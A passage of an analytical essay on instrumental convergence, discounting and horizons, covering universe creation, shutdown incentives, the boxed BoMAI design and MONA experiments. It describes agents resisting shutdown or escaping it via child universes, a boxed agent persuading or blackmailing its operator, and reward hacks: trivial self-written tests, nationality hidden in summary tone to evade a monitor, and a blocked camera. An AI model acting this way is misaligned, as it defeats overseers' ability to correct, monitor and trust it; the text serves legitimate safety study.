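| One proof of a theorem | Indifferent once it has the proof | Indifferent once it has the proof |
| As little suffering as possible | Opposes creation | No gain, even if the new universe has no suffering |
| The highest average happiness | Depends on whether new lives would beat the average | Favours creation |
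| Total happiness, counted only up to a ceiling | Favours creation only below the ceiling | Favours creation only below the ceiling |

The first goal, increasing the number of paperclips, fits the argument best. Some inhabitants of a typical universe may invent paperclips, and the number they make can't be less than zero. The agent therefore expects a gain from creating a new universe, even if it can't control what that universe contains.

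A child universe is useless to an agent that wants paperclips on Earth, because nothing can come back from it. The agent would do better to turn a 10-kilogram seed into 10,000 one-gram paperclips. Child universes are also useless for other goals tied to a place. In Reducing Suffering's *lab universes creating infinite suffering*, Brian Tomasik imagines an AI system with the present values of the United States military. It would aim to keep the country dominant throughout the galaxy and would plausibly ignore other universes.

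The agent that needs one proof might want more computing power than our universe can supply, if the proof is hard enough. Simulations would use the same limited computing power, and a child universe could never send back its answer. Creating a child universe would help only if the goal were for a proof to exist somewhere, even if the agent never sees it.

Tomasik argues that people who want to reduce suffering should oppose creating universes. If a random universe has any chance of containing suffering, creating infinitely many would create infinite suffering, including endless repetitions of the Holocaust. He also thinks that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one. *Creating New Universes*, an older forum discussion, raises a similar concern about small wild animals, whose short lives might contain more pain than happiness. It also notes that many people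 favour creating universes. When Tomasik polled about 100 people online, 37 were in favour and 62 were against.

An agent with this goal might still gather resources and technology to stop others from making universes. It would therefore share some of the paperclip maker's instrumental goals, even though the two disagree completely about how to use the power they gain.

For the fifth goal, suppose our universe has 10 billion people with an average happiness of 6 out of 10, and a new universe would add another 10 billion with an average of 4. The overall average would fall to 5, so an agent that cared about the average would not create the new universe. If the new universe's average were 7, the overall average would rise to 6.5, and the agent would create it. An agent that cared about total happiness would create the universe in both cases, because the total would rise.

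The last agent has no use for new universes once it reaches its ceiling. If our universe is enough to reach that ceiling, the agent would create another at most as a precaution against having miscounted.

The goal of reducing suffering is a counterexample to the claim that creating new universes serves any goal, because an agent with that goal would have reason not to create them. The claim is defensible only for agents that care about what happens in other universes, expect the contents to be good by their own standards, and always want more. Six examples can't show how common each kind of goal would be among real agents.

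### A tiny chance of a huge payoff

Even the first agent has reason to create a universe only if it expects to gain more paperclips than it gives up. Suppose it can either turn everything within reach into 10^55 paperclips, which rounds up the earlier figure, or first use 1% of its resources on an attempt to make a universe. The attempt has a one in 10^20 chance of working, and by making it the agent gives up 10^53 paperclips.

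If success would produce one universe with 10^55 paperclips, the expected gain is only 10^35, so the attempt is a very bad bet. The attempt would break even if success produced 10^73 paperclips, the number in 10^18 such universes. Self-reproducing inflation could in theory produce far more. If success would yield 10^100 paperclips, the expected gain is 10^80, and the agent should make the attempt even if it uses up everything the agent has.

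The agent gives up nearly certain benefits for something that almost certainly won't happen. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Even if you think the stranger is almost certainly lying, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the promised reward is big enough. Assigning the promise a lower probability doesn't solve the problem, because the stranger can always promise more.

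Creating universes would also have to compete for resources with other long shots. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers what someone who values the total amount of good in existence should do if our universe is small compared with others. If we live in a simulation run in a much richer universe, a future superintelligence could try to get out by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or by appealing to their altruism. It might also affect richer universes without leaving this one, if beings there base decisions on what we do. Dai proposes spending some of our universe's resources investigating such possibilities.

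Dai is unsure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He recommends that we put ourselves in a position to work out the right answer, not that we do the equivalent of paying the mugger. A mistake in philosophy could waste more value than our universe contains, and no experiment would reveal it. That is a good reason to keep resources in reserve and learn more before committing to anything, whichever long shot turns out to be best. The case for universe creation as the strategy that all agents would settle on is also weaker, because making a new universe is only one speculative way of getting past the limits of this one.

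### When every option has the same value

Comparing expected values no longer works if the payoff is infinite. A one in 10^20 chance of infinitely many paperclips has infinite expected value, but so does a one in 10^40 chance, so an agent that compares only expected values can't tell which is better. It also can't tell whether a careful attempt is better than doing nothing, if doing nothing leaves any chance that someone else will make the universes.

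There may already be infinitely many universes. Guth thinks that inflation probably produces child universes naturally, and in infinite numbers. Carl Shulman, quoted by Tomasik, objects that infinite happiness and suffering would then exist whatever we do. At most we could change their measure, the share of the whole that each kind of universe makes up, and on some accounts creating universes wouldn't change even that. Tomasik replies with an analogy. If there is a bubble above every whole number and we add a second bubble above every multiple of 25, there seem to be more bubbles than before, although the standard mathematical way of comparing infinite sets gives the same number. An agent that wants more paperclips needs a rule for such cases, because "more is better" isn't enough to decide them.

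A deeper problem arises even if every possible outcome is finite. Peter de Blanc considered an agent that, like AIXI, assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, so that there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, then under certain assumptions every policy has an undefined expected utility. De Blanc considers most of these assumptions plausible and one perhaps not so plausible.

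Such an agent gives a hypothesis roughly half the weight for each extra bit it takes to write down. But short programs can describe enormous numbers, so a few extra bits can raise the stakes by much more than they lower the probability. In a simplified example, the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Making a universe destroys 4 paperclips under the first hypothesis, creates 16 under the second, destroys 64 under the third, and so on. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives −2, +4, −8, +16 and so on. The running total goes −2, 2, −6, 10, −22, and never settles on a value.

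The same thing happens to the option of not making a universe, since not making one has equally extreme results under other hypotheses. The agent can no longer say that creating universes, or anything else, is best. This is awkward for the strongest version of the convergence claim, because the assumption that a new universe could do unlimited good is also what makes creation seem better than everything else.

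The usual remedy is bounded utility, a utility function with upper and lower limits. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post about agents that evaluate every possible universe, assumes bounded utility so that expected values converge.

If an agent's utility is bounded, a tiny chance of a huge gain can't dominate its decisions. Suppose the paperclip agent's utility from n paperclips is n/(n + 10^55), which rises with n but never reaches 1. If the agent uses everything in our universe, it gets 10^55 paperclips and a utility of 0.5. Spending 1% of those resources on an attempt to make a universe lowers this to about 0.4975. Even infinitely many paperclips would add only about 0.5, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least about one in 200, and the agent would reject a one in 10^20 chance.

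Whether an attempt is worthwhile depends heavily on how much of the agent's resources it would use. If it took only a millionth of them, a one in two million chance of success would be enough. Bounded utility therefore doesn't rule out universe creation as a strategy, but the chance of success must be realistic and in proportion to the resources used, which current physics can't establish.

Bounded utility alone doesn't determine when the agent should act. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it ever makes a universe and 0 if it never does. Because any finite delay leaves its score unchanged, it may wait forever and score 0, much like the agent without discounting in Lattimore and Hutter's game. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* discusses the same problem with an agent that has to press a button at least once. Histories in which the agent presses the button later and later approach the history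 in which it never does, yet they all score 1 and that history scores 0. The post excludes utility functions with such a sudden drop at the limit. It also notes that bounded utility functions typically include some discounting over time, which would make a universe worth less the later it came.

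## How discounting changes the best strategy

Discounting lowers the value of slow strategies, but a slower strategy may also produce more. The best strategy therefore depends on how fast resources can grow compared with how fast the agent discounts. The examples below use an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, and has a discount factor γ of 0.99 a year, which gives a discount rate ρ of about 0.01.

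### One large prize

Suppose the agent can have one paperclip now or a larger number later. A paperclip 1,000 years away counts as about 0.00004 of a paperclip now, so the agent should wait only if it would get more than about 23,000. At 100,000 years the weight is about 10^−436, so the agent would have to get about 10^436 paperclips to justify waiting, but all the matter within reach would make fewer than 10^55.

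A larger prize does little to offset the delay, because each tenfold increase makes up for only about 229 years. A prize of 10^55 paperclips is worth more than a single paperclip now only if it arrives within about 12,600 years. For 10^100 paperclips, the limit is about 22,900 years.

A child universe with typical contents would be worth much less. Our universe took 13.8 billion years to produce paperclips, and at γ = 0.99 a year, a payoff delayed that long has a weight of about 10^−60,000,000. Only a practically unlimited payoff could make up for that. For a more patient agent that discounted by one part in a million a year, a prize 100,000 years away would keep 90% of its value.

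### Expansion through space

If the agent sends out probes in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they have reached after t years is proportional to t³, so its resources can grow at most roughly that fast. Over very long distances they grow more slowly, because matter is sparser outside our galaxy and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach.

A stock proportional to t³ grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 3% at year 100, 1% at year 300 and 0.3% at year 1,000. The agent discounts by 1% a year, so if it had to use the whole stock at one moment, it should wait until year 300, when the growth rate falls to the discount rate. For a discount rate ρ, the stock's discounted value is proportional to t³ × e^(−ρt), which is highest at t = 3/ρ.

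| Year | Stock (year 1 = 1) | Weight | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 0.37 | 370,000 |
| 300 | 27 million | 0.05 | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.000045 | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 4 × 10^−44 | 4 × 10^−32 |

Faster probes would multiply every stock in the table by the same number, so the best year would not change. By year 300, even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would have covered less than 300 light years, and the far edge of the Milky Way is more than 100,000 light years away. The best year would be as late as year 100 million only if the agent discounted by no more than three millionths of a percent a year.

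Any constant discount rate eventually outweighs growth of this kind, but a small enough rate may take so long that it makes no practical difference. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives the example of protons, which may decay with a half-life of 10^30 years or more, shrinking everyone's resources exponentially. With a half-life of 10^30 years, the formula above puts the peak at about year 4 × 10^30, so proton decay is no reason to ignore the next trillion years.

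Tarsney's main model compares two ways to spend $1 million, on public health now or on reducing the risk of human extinction. The benefits of reducing extinction risk grow as people settle more stars, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. The model multiplies the benefits at time t by e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate of events that would wipe out whatever difference the money had made. Such an event could be a later catastrophe or the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. Under one set of cautious assumptions in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, reducing extinction risk is the better option when r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one such event every 7,400 years. An unpredictable future therefore reduces the value of long-term plans in the same way as a discount rate, even if the person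 spending the money doesn't prefer early benefits.

### Universes that make more universes

A child universe would make its own space, so universes that create more universes could escape the limit on growth within ours. Suppose the number of universes grows at a constant rate g, so there are e^(gt) after t years, and each adds one unit of value a year. The discounted value added in year t is then e^((g−ρ)t), where ρ is the discount rate. The table gives the totals for ρ = 0.01.

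| Growth rate g | Total over the first 1,000 years | Total with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.009 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.02 | 2.2 million | No limit |

If g is below ρ, the total is 1/(ρ−g), which is finite but can be very large. Once g reaches ρ, the total is infinite, so discounting alone doesn't remove the incentive to create universes. Even if the agent assigns only a tiny probability to a growth rate of ρ or more, the expected total is infinite, and the agent has the same trouble comparing its options as one that doesn't discount. Bounded utility would again avoid the problem.

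If inflation can continue forever, g could be far higher than any ordinary discount rate. Winitzki's *On time-reparametrization invariance in eternal inflation* describes how one inflating region becomes about 20 regions of the same size in one Hubble time, which during inflation is a tiny fraction of a second. Some of these regions stop inflating and fill with ordinary matter, while others keep inflating.

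Winitzki illustrates the process with a square that divides into smaller squares, each of which may divide again or stop. Suppose a square divides into four at each step, and each of the four has a 30% chance of continuing. The average number of squares still dividing grows by a factor of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 per step. With γ = 0.99 per step, the discounted number grows by a factor of 1.188, and the discounted total has no limit. With γ = 0.8, the discounted number shrinks by 4% per step, and the total is 25. These are averages, but the process has a 24% chance of stopping at the first step and about a 60% chance of eventually dying out. An agent that maximises expected value would accept those odds, because the cases in which the process continues make the average grow without limit.

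### Whose clock counts

The effect of a 1% annual discount rate depends on whether the agent's goal counts years by the agent's own clock or by the calendar. An agent that discounts by its own clock could set a timer, switch itself off for 100,000 years and wake up when the prize is ready. Hardly any time would have passed by its own count, so the prize would keep nearly all its value. Switching off would not help an agent that discounts by calendar time.

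Fast travel raises the same issue, because a moving clock runs slow. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a half-joking article with serious economics, asks how a merchant should calculate interest on goods that travel at close to the speed of light. Suppose two planets are 10 light years apart and a ship travels between them at 80% of the speed of light. A round trip takes 25 years by the planets' clocks and 15 by the ship's. At 5% interest, the merchant must earn back 3.4 times the initial outlay to break even if interest is calculated by the planets' clocks, but only 2.1 times if it is calculated by the ship's.

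Krugman argues that the merchant should discount using time measured on the planets' clocks. The merchant could have bought a bond at home instead, and the bond's value when the ship returns doesn't depend on how much time passed on board. The argument still holds if the merchant never returns, as long as somebody travels in the other direction and can collect on the bond.

A child universe meets neither condition, because it shares no clock with ours and nobody can carry goods or bonds between the two. Krugman's argument is also about what money could earn elsewhere, which doesn't determine how much an agent prefers early paperclips to late ones. The agent's goal therefore has to include a rule for discounting paperclips in the child universe. The table compares three possible rules for an agent with γ = 0.99 a year that creates a universe 10 years from now, where the first paperclips appear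 13.8 billion years after that universe begins.

| Rule | Weight of those paperclips | Effect of creating the universe a century later |
|---|---|---|
| Add the time before creation to the time inside the new universe | About 10^−60,000,000 | Value falls by 63% |
| Restart the clock when the new universe begins | About 10^−60,000,000 | None |
| Treat everything inside as happening at the moment of creation | 0.90 | Value falls by 63% |

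Under the last rule, the agent has a strong reason to create universes and to do it soon. If it restarts the clock each time, it has no reason to hurry and may postpone creation forever. The phrase "1% a year" fits all of these rules equally well.

Even a single inflating universe has no obvious common clock. In a version of Winitzki's model with typical values, most of the volume is still inflating at late times if we compare regions at the same age in seconds. If we compare them after they have expanded by the same amount, nearly all of the volume has stopped inflating. Winitzki also constructs a way of dividing spacetime into successive moments along which the total inflating volume shrinks towards zero. In all these descriptions the number of separate inflating regions keeps increasing, so eternal inflation isn't just an effect of the choice of clock. But the growth rate depends partly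 on that choice, so whether g exceeds ρ can depend on it too, and physics doesn't determine which clock the agent should use.

### Discount rates that fall with delay

The results so far assume a constant discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human choices, a reward after a delay of t is multiplied by 1/(1 + κt), where κ sets how steeply its value falls at first. With κ = 0.01 a year, waiting one year still reduces the reward's value by about 1%. But the reward keeps about 9% of its value after 1,000 years and 0.1% after 100,000, so a prize 100,000 years away needs to be only about 1,000 times as large as one available now to be worth the same.

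Hyperbolic discounting also removes the peak at year 300. After a long delay, the discounted value of a stock that grows as t³ is roughly proportional to t², so it keeps rising for as long as the stock grows that fast. With the steeper discount function 1/(1 + κt)^β, the discounted value eventually falls only if β is above 3. Discount weights can also fall faster than any exponential. With a weight of e^(−(t/100)²), where t is counted in years from a fixed date, the discounted value of a stock growing at any constant rate g eventually falls. A fixed end date is the extreme case, since the weight is zero after that date.

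A hyperbolic discounter makes very long-term plans but may not carry them out. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, note that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, yet prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1 per week produces both choices. When the $20 is available now, the $50 counts as $12.50. From three years away, the $50 counts as $0.31 and the $20 as $0.13. An agent that discounts this way could plan to invest its energy in probes three years from now, then spend it on paperclips when the time comes.

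Such an agent has a reason to restrict its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter compare it to a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening. They also treat the agent at different times as different players in a game. In their earlier paper, an agent can take 4 units at step 1 and stop, or take 1 unit and go on. If it goes on, it can take 3 units at step 2 and stop, or take 1 unit at step 2 and 3 more at step 3.

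| Rewards | Value as judged at step 1 | Value of what remains, as judged at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then nothing | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1 the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it prefers the last row. But at step 2 it will give the two remaining steps weights of 3 and 1, and it will take the 3 units immediately. If it can foresee this, it should take the 4 units at step 1, for a value of 8. If it could bind its later self, it would get 9, so it should give up anything worth less than 1 to do so. For agents like this, control over their own future choices is a further instrumental goal. *Being serious about non-commitment* applies the same reasoning to a government whose plans depend on who holds office later.

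Foresight helps even if the agent can't commit itself to a plan. In the earlier waiting game, an agent with a moving two-step horizon never collects. If it can predict its own later choices, one stable pattern is to collect 2/3 at step 2, because it foresees that it would wait again at step 3. Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss is at most the total amount by which the agent's weights change from step to step, so rounding errors in a discount function would not ruin its plans.

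A hyperbolic discounter could bind itself thoroughly by fixing its present discount weights to calendar dates. It would then never reverse a plan merely because time had passed, and it would become more patient over time. With κ = 0.01, a one-year delay reduces a reward's value by about 1% at the start but by less than 0.1% by year 1,000.

Power discounting, which gives step k a weight such as 1/k², has a similar effect from the outset. Hutter shows that with very similar weights, half of the remaining weight at step k lies within the next k steps. The agent's horizon therefore grows in proportion to its age, and Hutter remarks that people aged k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. Such an agent could have weak reasons to gather resources at first and much stronger ones later, without any change in its goal. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated exponential, hyperbolic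 and power discounting with an agent that already knew its simple environment, and reproduced several of the theoretical results.

A longer horizon also gives an agent more reason to learn. Suppose an experiment uses up 10 paperclips and has a 1% chance of revealing a method that makes 5 extra paperclips every year from next year on. At γ = 0.99 the expected gain is about 5 paperclips, which is less than the experiment uses. At γ = 0.999 it is about 50. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent with a constant discount rate has no reason to explore beyond a certain amount, because the benefits come too late. An agent that discounts steeply might therefore never find out whether it could make a universe.

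### Discounting for risk

How much of its output an agent should devote to safety depends on whether it discounts the future out of preference or because of risk. Suppose an agent produces one paperclip a year and can use 40% of its output for protection that halves its yearly risk of destruction.

| Agent | Expected value without protection | Expected value with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly risk, no preference for early rewards | 100 | 120 |
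| No risk, preference for early rewards (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 60 |
| 1% yearly risk and the same preference | 50 | 40 |

The first two agents give the same weight to each future paperclip if they do nothing, but only the first should give up some output to protect itself. Halving its risk doubles its expected lifetime from 100 years to 200, which more than makes up for the lost output. The third agent would also benefit from being safer, but it cares too little about the extra years to justify losing output. A strong preference for early rewards therefore gives an agent less reason to survive, while a high risk of destruction can give it more reason to reduce that risk.

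Lattimore and Hutter say that exponential discounting is usually justified by assuming that at each step the agent may die "(and not care about the future after death)". The assumption in brackets is false of an agent that wants paperclips to exist anywhere, whoever makes them. Destroying that agent would end its work but wouldn't reduce the value of what it left behind. If it expected someone to shut it down, it could have a reason to create a child universe first, because nobody could reach that universe once it had separated. But if the agent discounts because it prefers early rewards, whatever the universe contains much later is worth almost nothing to it.

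An agent may not share its designers' reason for discounting. Suppose they choose γ = 0.99 because they expect a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, and write that number into the utility function. The agent then behaves as if it preferred early rewards, because making itself safer doesn't change the number. If it also knows about the real risk, it counts the same risk twice, like the third agent in the table. Lattimore and Hutter describe an alternative, proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, that leaves discounting out of the goal and lets the environment contain the risks. This allows much more complex preferences about timing, but designers lose a direct way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is. It also leaves the agent with its full incentive to reduce the risk of shutdown.

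Real risks are rarely constant or precisely known. Suppose an agent thinks its yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 45%, almost all of it from the case where the risk is low. If the risk were constant and halfway between the two, the chance would be about 0.6%. Uncertainty about risk therefore makes the distant future count for more than it would under a constant risk equal to the average. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but it need not make the agent change its mind, because an agent that survives for a long time has learned that its risk is probably low.

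### Whether discount rates should match real risks

Some people object that a rational agent would set its discount rate to match something real, such as the risk that it will be destroyed, the speed at which paperclips rust, or the interest it could earn. On this view, a steep discount rate is a mistake that a sufficiently intelligent agent would correct, so we could learn little about advanced agents from the first two examples in this section.

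The objection is right about risk. An agent that expects destruction at 1% a year when the true figure is 0.01% has a false belief that better evidence should correct. But an agent that prefers one paperclip today to two next century need not be wrong about any fact. Like Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, it could plan flawlessly for what it cares about. Rewriting its goal to value the distant future more would usually lead to fewer early paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to make the change.

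Interest rates affect what such an agent does without changing what it values. Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 2% a year. The patient one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the impatient one spends 3%. After 500 years, the patient agent has about 13,000 units and the impatient one about half a unit. The impatient agent hasn't failed by its own standards, since it spent more in the early years, when spending mattered most to it. But where agents can save and compete over long periods, patient ones will tend to control most of the resources. This is some reason to expect the most powerful agents of the distant future to have low discount rates, even if greater intelligence doesn't lower an agent's rate.

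## Fixed deadlines and short horizons

A fixed deadline, unlike gradual discounting, makes an agent's reasons to prepare for the future weaken as the date approaches and then disappear. How early they weaken depends on how quickly resources make up for what the agent used to acquire them.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose an agent has ten steps and starts with one unit of resources. At each step it can either grow its resources or produce output equal to its current resources without using them up. Its goal is to maximize its total output by the end of step 10.

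The best plan is easiest to find by working backward from the last step. Nothing comes after step 10, so the agent should produce then. Suppose growing doubles its resources. At step 9, growing and producing are equally good, because each unit of resources can either produce one unit of output immediately or become two units and produce one extra unit of output at step 10. At step 8, growing gives up one unit of output but adds one at each of the two remaining steps, so growing is better. Its advantage is larger still at every earlier step. The agent therefore grows for the first 8 or 9 steps and produces for the rest. Either plan yields 512 units, compared with 10 if it produces from the start.

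If gathering resources raises later output by only 10%, the agent gives up one unit of output to gain 0.1 at each later step. Even at step 1, only nine steps remain, so the agent would lose 1 unit and gain 0.9, and it produces from the start instead. Gathering raises total output only if the agent has more than 11 steps in total, because it takes ten later steps to make up for the one lost. For a growth rate g, gathering raises total output when the number of steps left, including the present one, is more than 1 + 1/g.

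| Growth per step | Gathering pays if the steps left exceed | Steps spent gathering, out of 10 | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 25% | 5 | 5 or 6 | 15 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 or 8 | 51 |
| 100% | 2 | 8 or 9 | 512 |

With 100 steps instead of 10, even the agent in the first row should gather for 89 or 90 steps, which would raise its output from 100 units to about 53,000.

Whether a horizon is short therefore depends on how quickly an investment returns more resources than it used. A power station can't do this in an hour, but a program that can copy itself to an idle computer in a minute might do it many times over. Real growth also runs into limits, such as a shortage of idle computers, and an agent that reached one would switch to production earlier than the example suggests.

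### End dates, moving horizons and episodes

Designers could limit an agent by writing an expiry date into its utility function, so that nothing after the end of 2100 counts. The agent would still have more than 70 years to gather resources, and for most of that time it would have nearly as much reason to resist shutdown as an agent with no end date. By late 2099, it would lose about a year of output if shut down.

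After its expiry date in 2100, the agent is indifferent between running and stopping, so it has no reason either to resist being shut down or to shut itself down. Designers who want it to stop have to arrange that separately.

A deadline can remove a reason for restraint as well as a reason for ambition, because the agent ignores any harm that comes after the date. Suppose it manages a forest that can supply one unit of timber a year indefinitely, or 20 units at once if the agent fells every tree. Its best plan is to take one unit a year and fell the whole forest in 2100. An agent with no end date and a discount factor of 0.99 a year would never fell the whole forest, because a permanent supply is worth 100 units to it.

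If the horizon moves forward with each step, the end never gets closer. Suppose the agent in the first example always looks ten steps ahead. If growth is 10% per step, it produces at every step and never gathers. If growth is 100%, it keeps putting off production, as the moving-horizon agent in Lattimore and Hutter's waiting game kept putting off its reward. Unless it foresees that it will keep delaying, it gathers forever and produces nothing. So a moving horizon can lead to more gathering than a fixed deadline of the same length.

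Dividing an agent's operation into separate episodes gives it a series of deadlines. At each step it cares only about the rest of the current episode, so it has no reason to save anything for the next one, though it may do so by accident. If resources grow 100% per step and each episode lasts ten steps, the agent ends an episode with at least 256 times the resources it started with. If those resources carry over, three episodes multiply them by more than 16 million, although the agent never planned that far ahead. To prevent this, designers have to reset the agent's resources between episodes.

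| Kind of limit | Reason to survive | Reason to gather resources | Harm the agent ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Fades as the date approaches | Ends when too little time is left for payback | Anything after the date |
| Moving horizon | Stays the same, but covers only the next few steps | Permanent if payback is quick, otherwise absent | Anything beyond the next few steps |
| Separate episodes | Fades during each episode, then returns | Follows the same pattern within each episode | Anything after the current episode |

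### An agent in a sealed room

A short episode limits an agent's ambitions only if the agent can't use the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ends. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) designed an agent and a room that together are meant to guarantee this. They call the agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) and present it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

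BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying short texts on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1, and BoMAI tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode. To leave, the operator has to press a button that ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then it has received all of the episode's reward, so money or computers outside are useless to it, even if it has learned how to get them.

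Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to keep the episode going. Suppose 50 steps remain and it expects a reward of 0.8 at each. It would lose 40 points if the operator left now, so it would gain by persuading the operator to stay.

BoMAI also has to learn how its rewards work, and it could get this wrong. It could infer that its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI acted on the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change the stored number.

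Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having BoMAI, before it has any evidence, give less weight to hypotheses that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, needing 20 extra units cuts the starting weight to about a millionth. Memory used between episodes carries no penalty, so BoMAI can wait until then to work out what has changed outside. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current rewards should need more memory, because it has to keep track of those events during the episode.

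They prove two main results:

- BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions for whole episodes when it expects to learn a lot from this. The chance that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
- With a strong enough memory penalty, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles for good on harmless hypotheses can be as close to 1 as its designers like. A harmless hypothesis is one in which BoMAI can't raise its current rewards by way of the outside world. This proof also assumes that every harmful hypothesis that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one.

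The second result holds only in the limit and doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, probably long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Their evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those that worked in larger environments used more memory. No real computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times.

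Even if everything works as intended, BoMAI has a reason to be convincing but no reason to be correct where the operator can't tell the difference. It could send the operator out with a persuasive plan that does great damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against the plan. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

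### Training for one step at a time

BoMAI is a theoretical design, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on working systems at Google DeepMind. It focuses on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and specifically on hacks of two or more steps, where an early step sets up a later payoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits each action only with the reward at that step, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer must base this approval on a prediction, without looking at what the action led to.

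Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system then has an incentive to influence its present situation and rewards but not later ones. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and got a reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to make the tests trivial. Asked for code to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate, high-quality ones.

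In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it based only on that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model scored +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

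The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

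The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the DeepMind team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward by blocking the camera and scoring twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. The DeepMind team also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, and the agent unlearned this behavior.

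When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon in Camera Dropbox, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they changed the grid so that blocking the view took two or three boxes, the agent started doing so only at longer horizons. As in the ten-step example, the agent's behavior depends on how its horizon compares with the time the strategy takes to produce a benefit.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that considers only the next reward happens to choose the best path and scores 91, while one that considers two rewards scores −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack because that step brings a high reward by itself. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

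### The cost of a short horizon

People may not want to use short-sighted agents if these are much less capable than far-sighted ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose failures people could still detect and fix. BoMAI has a different drawback. Michael Cohen told the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, in a 2024 podcast that an agent in a sealed room would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact rapidly with the economy.

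The loss can be small if the overseer has good judgement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the best possible continuation, training for one step at a time finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value of an expert's continuation, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert, and may get more because it picks the best next action at every step and the expert might not.

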